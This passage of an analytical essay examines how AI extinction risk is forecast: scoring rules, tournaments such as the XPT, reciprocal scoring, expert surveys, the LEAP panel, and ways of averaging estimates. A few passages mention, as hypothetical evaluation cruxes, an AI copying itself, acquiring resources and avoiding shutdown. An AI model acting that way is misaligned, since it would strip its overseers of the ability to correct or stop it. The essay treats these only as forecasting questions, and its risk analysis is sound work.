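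Their answer is about a hundred million with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01 here. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which are one event in a hundred. On those events, F's average advantage is of order ε in log score and ε² in Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is of order ε² and ε³, respectively.

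Luck also makes F's and G's scores differ. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so the average over N forecasts has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N). We can detect F's advantage only if this standard deviation is much smaller than the advantage. Ignoring constant factors, N must be about 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) for the log score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. They conclude that a systematic overestimate of rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

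### What changes if F and G answer the same questions

These enormous numbers depend on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. Most of the luck in the calculation comes from one forecaster getting more predictable events than the other. Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this luck by giving everyone the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers and get identical scores on every question with a true probability of 1% or more, so we could ignore those questions and compare the two only where G says "1%".

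The following calculation is not Narayanan and Kapoor's, and it doesn't come from any other published source. Take an event whose true probability p is below ε. If it doesn't happen, F's log score beats G's by about ε − p. If it does, which has probability p, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). So F's expected lead on the question is about

(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

If p is spread evenly between 0 and ε, the first part averages ε/2 and the second ε/4, so the mean lead is ε/2 − ε/4 = ε/4. The variance comes almost entirely from the few events that happen. It is about the average of p × [ln(ε/p)]², which is also ε/4. With ε = 0.01, both are 0.0025.

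Over N questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025N, with a standard deviation of 0.05√N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

0.0025N = 1.645 × 0.05√N, so N ≈ 1,080

About 1,100 questions are therefore enough, compared with a hundred million in the original calculation. The bell curve is a rough approximation when so few of the events happen, and an exact calculation gives a figure nearer 1,400. With the Brier score, the same approximation gives about 800. Samples of this size are enough because, if G says "1%" 1,100 times, we should expect 11 of the events to happen, but only five or six will. If we also count the questions on which F and G agree, the total rises to about 110,000, which is still about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure.

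Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose forecaster A says "1%" about each of 300 events whose true probability is one in a million, and forecaster B says "one in a million". Almost certainly none of the events will happen. If A were right, there would be only about a 5% chance of that, so the record is evidence against A's forecasts. But it wouldn't show that B is right, because a probability of one in 10,000 would fit it almost as well.

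So it is possible in principle to identify someone who habitually overestimates rare events, but collecting over a thousand suitable questions would take a lot of work, and the calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent. The outcomes of questions about AI often aren't, since one technical advance can settle many of them at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone who, in 2023, answers questions about American politics in 2025. If they guess who will win the presidential election and base every other answer on that guess, they have an even chance of an excellent score, which makes them more likely to top the ranking than a calibrated forecaster is.

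Prizes for the top few forecasters encourage this sort of gamble. They can also encourage caution. When MacKay was leading his department's World Cup prediction tournament, he submitted safer probabilities than the ones he had calculated so that he couldn't lose.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the log score pushes estimates upwards, because a forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They say that a forecaster who is unsure between several values should rationally choose the higher end of the range, although they add in a footnote that the best report is the mean. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. The mean is 0.505%, which is about half the higher value and 50 times the lower one. But this is the correct probability of catastrophe given her beliefs, so the log score hasn't pushed her estimate too high.

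A more serious difficulty is that skill on questions we can score may not carry over to questions we can't. Even if F proved excellent at predicting rare coups, earthquakes and epidemics, we wouldn't know whether to trust F on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to a forecaster with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record wouldn't persuade us, because predicting alien landings is too unlike predicting elections. Anyone grading a forecaster therefore faces the same reference class problem as the forecaster.

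### What a track record has shown so far

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was partly an attempt to find out whether catastrophe forecasts can be scored. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions about threats to humanity to 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, covering AI, climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises how the participants did on them.

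Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily explain. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and a rule that ignores such events scores very well until one occurs.

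Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for log penalties of 3.77 and 2.45. On this result and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

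The experts' four successes on AI all depended on whether AI would improve quickly, so they are closer to one successful bet than four. The experts' optimism about technology helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

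This undermines a popular argument for the lower estimates of AI risk. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that, if we trust any of the XPT's numbers, we should trust the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that skilled forecasters outperform subject experts. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction was far below the experts'. The later results give no reason to prefer either group's estimates, since neither group was more accurate overall.

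But the result doesn't show that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant, and luck makes real correlations look smaller. If luck caused three quarters of the variation in accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. Few of the 38 questions concerned AI, and none concerned a catastrophe like the ones in the long-run questions. Most participants were also already skilled, which left less variation in skill to correlate with their risk estimates. Some of them may have real insight into the long run despite the near-zero correlation, but the result gives us no way to identify them.

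The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. These results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends getting results sooner through frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to twenty-four months away. These would show who understands AI progress, but someone could predict every milestone correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems that reach them.

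### Scoring forecasters against each other

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward good forecasts without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The organisers can score the forecasts as soon as both groups have answered, even on a question about extinction. The idea is that if you expect the other group to be careful and accurate, the best way to predict their answer is to work out the right one.

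Rewarding people for matching answers doesn't automatically make them research carefully. The paper imagines three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. Each outcome is stable because nobody can gain by changing their answer alone. To make the careful answer the only stable one, the paper assumes that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

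The paper also describes several ways the method could fail. A forecaster who thinks the others are too optimistic might copy their optimism. Another might ignore a valuable piece of evidence because she thinks nobody else has seen it. The paper's solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the evidence, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. To prevent cheating and laziness, the organisers can keep team members anonymous and require everyone to contribute to the discussion.

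The paper's mathematical model makes the most important assumption clearer. A forecaster who reports f receives a payoff of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where θ is the true answer, f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of making an effort e. The numbers α and π represent how much the forecaster cares about the truth and how large the prize is. Each person does some research and obtains an estimate of θ that is imperfect but unbiased, so that their errors tend to cancel out. More effort makes the estimate more precise, and a larger prize encourages more effort.

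However, if everyone's research is biased in the same direction, they will still agree with each other and collect the prize, and no one could detect the mistake from the scores. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort gets anyone closer to the truth about AI catastrophe, because there is so little evidence to find. They also point out that the XPT has published its median estimates, which future forecasters can easily use to predict each other. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learnt anything about AI.

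Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in an online experiment in June 2021. They asked 1,284 people to predict outcomes such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead, and randomly assigned them to three groups. They told one group it would be judged by Brier score, the reciprocal group that it would be judged by how closely it matched a panel of superforecasters, and the third that accuracy wouldn't affect its reward. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the Brier group had a small but statistically significant advantage.

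This is good evidence that trying to match experts can encourage people to make accurate short-run forecasts, although the paper has not been peer reviewed. It is weaker evidence about AI catastrophe. The questions concerned things with plenty of recent data, and the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the outcomes correctly. Participants were therefore matching a target closely tied to reality, which nobody can provide for extinction.

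*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), by Matt Clancy, relies on a similar measure when choosing between estimates of biological catastrophe. He notes that XPT participants with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting other people's forecasts, and he counts this as a reason to trust the lower estimates. It is a weak reason, because someone may predict a group's forecasts well by understanding the group rather than the risk.

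Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat such measures as a "silver standard", to be used cautiously alongside objective scores. They suggest trusting a measure only when it reduces random variation or bias in the estimates, or helps predict things we can check.

### Improving forecasts of small probabilities

Even with the right incentives, people find small probabilities hard to estimate. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) reports that people tend to overestimate the chances of rare events. Researchers can try to correct this by adjusting the forecasts afterwards, but they need a record of similar forecasts to know how large the error is. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%.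 Many estimates of the chance of extinction from AI fall well outside that range.

Some evidence suggests that good forecasters can usefully distinguish between small probabilities. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who co-wrote a study of precision in geopolitical forecasting, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that exact numbers improved accuracy most on very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Describing both 2% and 0.2% as "very unlikely" would lose information, at least for the kinds of events those forecasters had practised on.

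Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose several ways to improve estimates of existential risk. Forecasters could practise with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where the organisers can check the answers. They could also break a catastrophe into a tree of conditional steps and estimate several moderate probabilities instead of one tiny one. If a catastrophe requires three steps with chances of 20%, 10% and 5%, each given the ones before it, the overall chance is 0.1%. This makes the reasoning easier to examine, but the individual estimates can still be wrong, and the total will be too low if the tree leaves out a route to catastrophe.

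They also recommend checking forecasts for coherence, which can be done before any outcome is known. For example, people sometimes give a war anywhere in the world a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give to war in each region, which can't be right if the regional wars are mutually exclusive.

Some people would penalise underestimates of existential risk more than equally large overestimates, because failing to prepare for extinction would be much worse than preparing unnecessarily. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this because forecasters would have a reason to report more risk than they believed in, and policymakers would no longer know what the numbers meant. They prefer to get honest probabilities first and then let policymakers decide how much caution those probabilities justify.

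*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw examples of the odds of other unlikely events. A scoring rule can encourage people to report their credence, but we can't use it to determine which of two such different answers is their credence.

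## What expert judgement on AI risk has produced

Nobody can check forecasts of an AI catastrophe against enough outcomes, so most people who want a figure ask experts for one. Researchers have put versions of the question to thousands of AI scientists, as well as to superforecasters, leaders of the AI safety movement and, recently, AI systems. The median answers range from under 0.1% to over 60%, depending on the group asked, the event and the time frame.

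### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started with opposing views of expert intuition. Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds, while Kahneman had studied confident professionals whose predictions were hardly better than guesses. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must provide regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Chess masters meet both conditions, and so do nurses who can sense that a premature baby has an infection before tests confirm it. People who pick shares or predict distant political events generally don't. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they meet the conditions.

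Kahneman and Klein also pointed out that a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. An AI researcher who changes how a model learns can often see within days whether it helped, and after years of this her hunches about training may be very good. But she has never seen people either keep or lose control of a superhuman system. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, concedes that its respondents are experts in AI but have no known talent for forecasting.

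So we shouldn't trust a "10%" just because an AI expert feels it is about right. But she might have reached it by reasoning, which doesn't always require practice at the same task. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, though nobody had any experience of atomic explosions. People trusted the answer because they could check the physics. An expert on AI risk who wants similar trust has to offer an argument that others can check.

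Structured elicitation aims to get more from experts than their hunches. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts before using their judgement. Each expert answers the questions of interest and about ten others from the same field whose answers the organisers already know. For each quantity, she gives a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If only four of the ten true values fall inside her ranges, she is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 attempts. Cooke gives the most weight to experts whose ranges are both reliable and narrow, and may give the worst performers no weight at all.

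Weighting experts by their accuracy on test questions works best when those questions resemble the real ones. How accurately an engineer estimates past valve failures is some evidence of how accurately she will estimate future ones. Organisers could test AI experts on benchmark scores or the cost of computing, but the XPT found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk. Weighting its participants by their accuracy would therefore probably have changed the group's estimate very little.

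Granger Morgan, who spent decades eliciting judgements from scientists about climate and pollution, is more cautious. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014), he says we should first ask whether a question has any experts, since people can know a lot about a subject without being able to predict it. He recommends long interviews in which experts review the evidence and try to explain how they could be wrong. He also warns against averaging the answers of experts who have different views of how the world works. In most surveys of AI risk, respondents enter a number without any such interview.

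### Superforecasters and AI experts

The XPT gave its participants much more time. Over several months in 2022, they made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams, and could revise them throughout. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

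Individuals differed far more than these medians suggest. The middle 90% of superforecasters and experts gave estimates from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. The tournament's organisers had hoped to learn which arguments persuaded people, but months of discussion changed very few minds.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 a median probability of 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave it 0.12%, and neither side moved far towards the other.

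The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the questions that both sides considered most relevant was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer to a top question like this would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the two sides by only about 1 point.

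The two groups were much closer on a longer and broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go badly wrong, but not by 2100, so an estimate of 0.12% by 2100 can come from someone who is quite worried about the long run.

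### What AI researchers answer

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, an organisation that has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity or disempower it in a similarly permanent and severe way. They randomly assigned some respondents to one of two other versions of the question. One replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other limited the question to the next 100 years.

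| What would cause extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

If people go extinct because they can't control advanced AI, then advances in AI have caused their extinction. The version of the question about control describes a narrower event, so its probability should be no higher, but respondents gave it a higher one. A standard test on the published figures suggests that a difference in means this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. A similar gap had appeared in 2022. Each person saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group rated a catastrophe as more likely when the question included a way for it to happen. Psychologists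 have found that a more detailed story about floods and earthquakes can likewise seem more probable than the broader event that includes it.

AI Impacts collected responses for its latest survey round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisation invited people at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median doubled to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

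Opinion shifted less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them answer 10% or higher. The mean rose by only about 2 percentage points. The sample also probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where those companies publish less than they used to.

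In 2023, 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

Field's survey found one cluster of experts who saw AI as a tool and another who saw it as an agent. The results suggest that researchers disagree partly because some are less familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among people who knew the literature on scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

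Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the arguments. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already find AI risk implausible have little reason to read about it. The relationship between familiarity and scepticism was also often weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for only about 5% of the variation. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages to read, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their opinions. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of scepticism, the passages might have had more effect, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

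### Groups that already care about the risk

In February 2026, organisers surveyed people due to attend a summit on existential risk, many of them leaders in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability given for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence was 2033.

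These people have probably thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but they also chose to work on it, usually because they already believed the risk was high. A survey of priests would similarly find that most people who have studied theology for years believe in God. We can't tell how much of the 25% comes from what they have learnt and how much from the beliefs that brought them into the field.

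Testimony from inside the companies has the same problem. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the sample isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

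Estimates can be very high when the audience selects itself, as it did at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk about his book, then answered questions from a moderator and the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

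The talk affected newcomers most. Of those who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some of the changes may be a reasonable response to new arguments, but the newcomers had just heard a persuasive speaker make one side's case, and the survey had no comparison group. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may also have felt social pressure to report higher estimates.

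### A panel that separates two futures

The most useful recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In its ninth wave, from May to June 2026, the panel estimated the probability that, within a five-year period, AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

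| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The two rows differ by a factor of five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Someone who doesn't know how fast AI will improve could accept both rows and still be unsure where between 2% and 10% to put the overall risk by 2100. With rapid progress, the panel's median expert also put the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributed about two thirds of it to AI.

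Experts with higher and lower estimates mostly agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach the 10% threshold. Some expected smaller accidents to frighten governments into acting first, and many thought such accidents were likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage.

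The figures below come from the main studies. They should not be read as repeated measurements of the same quantity.

| Who answered | When | Event | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in the XPT | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the XPT | 2022 | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 5% |
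| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | None | 40–60% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
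| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 10% |

### What moves the answers apart from evidence

Some of these differences are appropriate, because the questions cover different events and deadlines. But answers also change when the event stays almost the same. The 2023 survey asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad", with extinction as the example, was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. We would expect the 9% to be the higher figure, because that question assumes that the powerful machines will exist. People probably give catastrophe a lower probability when the question also lists the other possible outcomes.

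Questions about dates show even larger effects. In 2023, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. In the 2024 round, the dates were 2042 and 2098. Yet a machine that could do every task in every job could presumably do the jobs. Half of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, while the others gave years for fixed probabilities. On the task question, those given fixed years put the 50% date 34 years away, and the others put it 17 years away.

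A survey's organisers can also limit the available answers. The lowest choice at the Harvard event was "under 5%", so someone who put the risk at one in a million had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 4%. Four of the seven choices were above 40%. People often assume the middle of a list is a normal answer, and the middle choice here was 40–60%, "roughly a coin flip". AI Impacts instead let researchers type any number.

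Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In another sample, 51% gave the risk a probability of at least 10%. These results are compatible, because people can believe in a danger without putting it first, but a journalist could cite the 3% to show that researchers aren't worried or the 51% to show that they are.

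Even a carefully defined "catastrophe" can include smaller events than the word suggests. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 experts judged that, if things carry on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10% chance of producing catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.08% to 1%. These results conflict much less than they appear to, because the studies use different thresholds. A LEAP catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, whereas the Delphi study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, so five years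 of losses at that rate would pass $100 billion, although AI would be responsible for only some of them.

### The LEAP question that changed meaning

LEAP's researchers asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid-progress scenario. The average expert's answer was 23%. The report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording after readers criticised it, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

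The share of panellists someone expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the probability they give to rapid progress. Suppose Maria is sure that exactly 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", because there are always a few enthusiasts. She answers 23%, although she thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will agree with them. Tom thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone chooses "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. He also answers 23%, but only his answer is a probability of rapid progress.

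The distinction matters for estimates of catastrophe. It is tempting to combine the 23% with the experts' figures for 2100 as follows:

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% ≈ 3.8%

This would be a reasonable rough estimate if 23% were the chance of rapid progress and all other progress were slow. But the 23% is a predicted share of votes, so the result isn't the probability of anything. Researchers have good reason to ask about other people's future opinions, since a vote in 2030 can settle the question even if "rapid progress" is vague, though readers then have to remember that the answer is about a vote.

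### Who replies, and what they have read

Most of the researchers AI Impacts contacts never reply. In 2023 it promised respondents $50 and described the survey only vaguely in its invitations, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be more likely than others to take part. The response rate was 15%, which is normal for a large survey of experts, and AI Impacts checked for serious bias and found no sign of it. The response rate fell to 10% in the next round.

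In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, about 40% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Paul Christiano, in a comment on the paper, considered how much non-response could have affected that figure. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, he reasoned, the true share would be about 20%. That would still be one researcher in five. The worried respondents were about 6% of everyone contacted, so without any assumption about who replies, the true share could in principle be anywhere from 6% to 91%, though nobody thinks either extreme is likely.

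*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. This optimism could push estimates of catastrophe up or down. Researchers who expect AI to become extremely powerful have more reason to fear it, but people who expect AI to kill them are unlikely to spend their careers building it.

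Experts are also influenced by each other's estimates, and this influence is harder to remove. After years of headlines about "10%", a researcher who has never studied the question knows which answer will seem respectable. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes how headlines in January 2024 all presented the median from the 2023 survey as the view of "researchers". People invited to the next survey could have read those headlines.

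*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. When researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models named loss of control as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

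Kauk doesn't treat this agreement as 241 independent judgements. The models were trained on much of the same text, which may have included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers' training choices may also have pushed the models towards similar answers. The more expensive models gave somewhat higher estimates, which could mean that better reasoning raises the estimate, or just that those models have memorised more of what people have written.

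### Does disagreement make the numbers empty?

The estimates vary so widely that most of them must be far from correct, if there is a correct probability given the evidence we have. That probability can't be close to both 0.12% and 20%. Someone choosing an expert at random would therefore have little reason to trust that expert's number. Critics often go further and treat the spread as proof that the estimates mean nothing.

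But some of the estimates could still be well founded. If half of a jury thinks a defendant is almost certainly guilty and the other half thinks he is almost certainly innocent, the evidence may still clearly favour one side, and some jurors may have misunderstood it. To find out, we would have to examine their reasons rather than count their votes.

The disagreement also has a pattern that random guesses would lack. Experts who expect AI to behave like a tool worry less than those who expect it to behave like an agent. LEAP's experts give much higher estimates for rapid progress than for slow progress. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration come much closer when the question covers a thousand years. People's views also persist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that when 264 of LEAP's experts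 and superforecasters answered a question about AI's overall impact again after nine months, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer on a ten-level scale. The average rose by 0.2 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, so they responded to events, but gradually.

These patterns show that the numbers reflect real and fairly stable opinions, but not that those opinions are accurate. The language models were also fairly consistent when Kauk asked them repeatedly, and much of that consistency may come from training on the same material. Agreement is therefore a poor test of how much evidence lies behind the estimates. The models agree with one another without having much independent evidence, and human experts could disagree widely even if some of them had a great deal.

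### Does averaging help?

If individual experts are unreliable, we might hope that their mistakes cancel out. There is a simple reason to expect some improvement. Suppose that the correct probability is θ. For any group of estimates,

(error of the average)² = average squared error of the individuals − spread of the estimates

where the spread is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average. Since the spread can't be negative, the average always does at least as well as the typical member by this measure. Suppose θ is 4%, and take the two medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.12% and 20%. Their average is about 10%, which is 6 percentage points too high. The squared errors of the two estimates are about 15 and 256, an average of 135.5. The spread is 98.8, and the difference, 36.7, is the squared error of the average. So the average does much better than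 the typical estimate here, but worse than the sceptics' estimate on its own. If θ were 18%, it would do worse than the concerned group's.

Large groups help much less when their members make the same mistakes. If every pair of people has errors with a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. AI Impacts received 1,489 answers to its extinction questions in the latest round. If ρ were just 0.1, those answers would be worth about ten independent ones, and no number of extra respondents could ever raise the total above ten. Nobody knows the real correlation. But researchers who attend the same conferences, read the same papers and answer the same leading question surely share some errors, and no average can remove an error that everybody shares.

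We also have to choose an average. In the 2023 survey, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority of researchers gave very high estimates. Someone could honestly report either as what AI researchers think. The geometric mean is another option, and many forecasters prefer to apply it to odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying the odds for 0.12% and 20% and taking the square root gives odds of about 0.017, or a probability of 1.7%. The ordinary mean of the same two estimates is 10%, almost six times as high.

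Whether the geometric or the ordinary mean is better depends on why the experts disagree. If their errors are independent, and each expert is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is a sensible way to combine their estimates. But a single estimate of exactly zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are, and seven XPT participants gave that answer. If one group basically understands the situation and the other doesn't, and we can't tell which, the ordinary mean makes more sense. The risk then has an equal chance of being about 20% or about 0.1%, which averages to about 10%.

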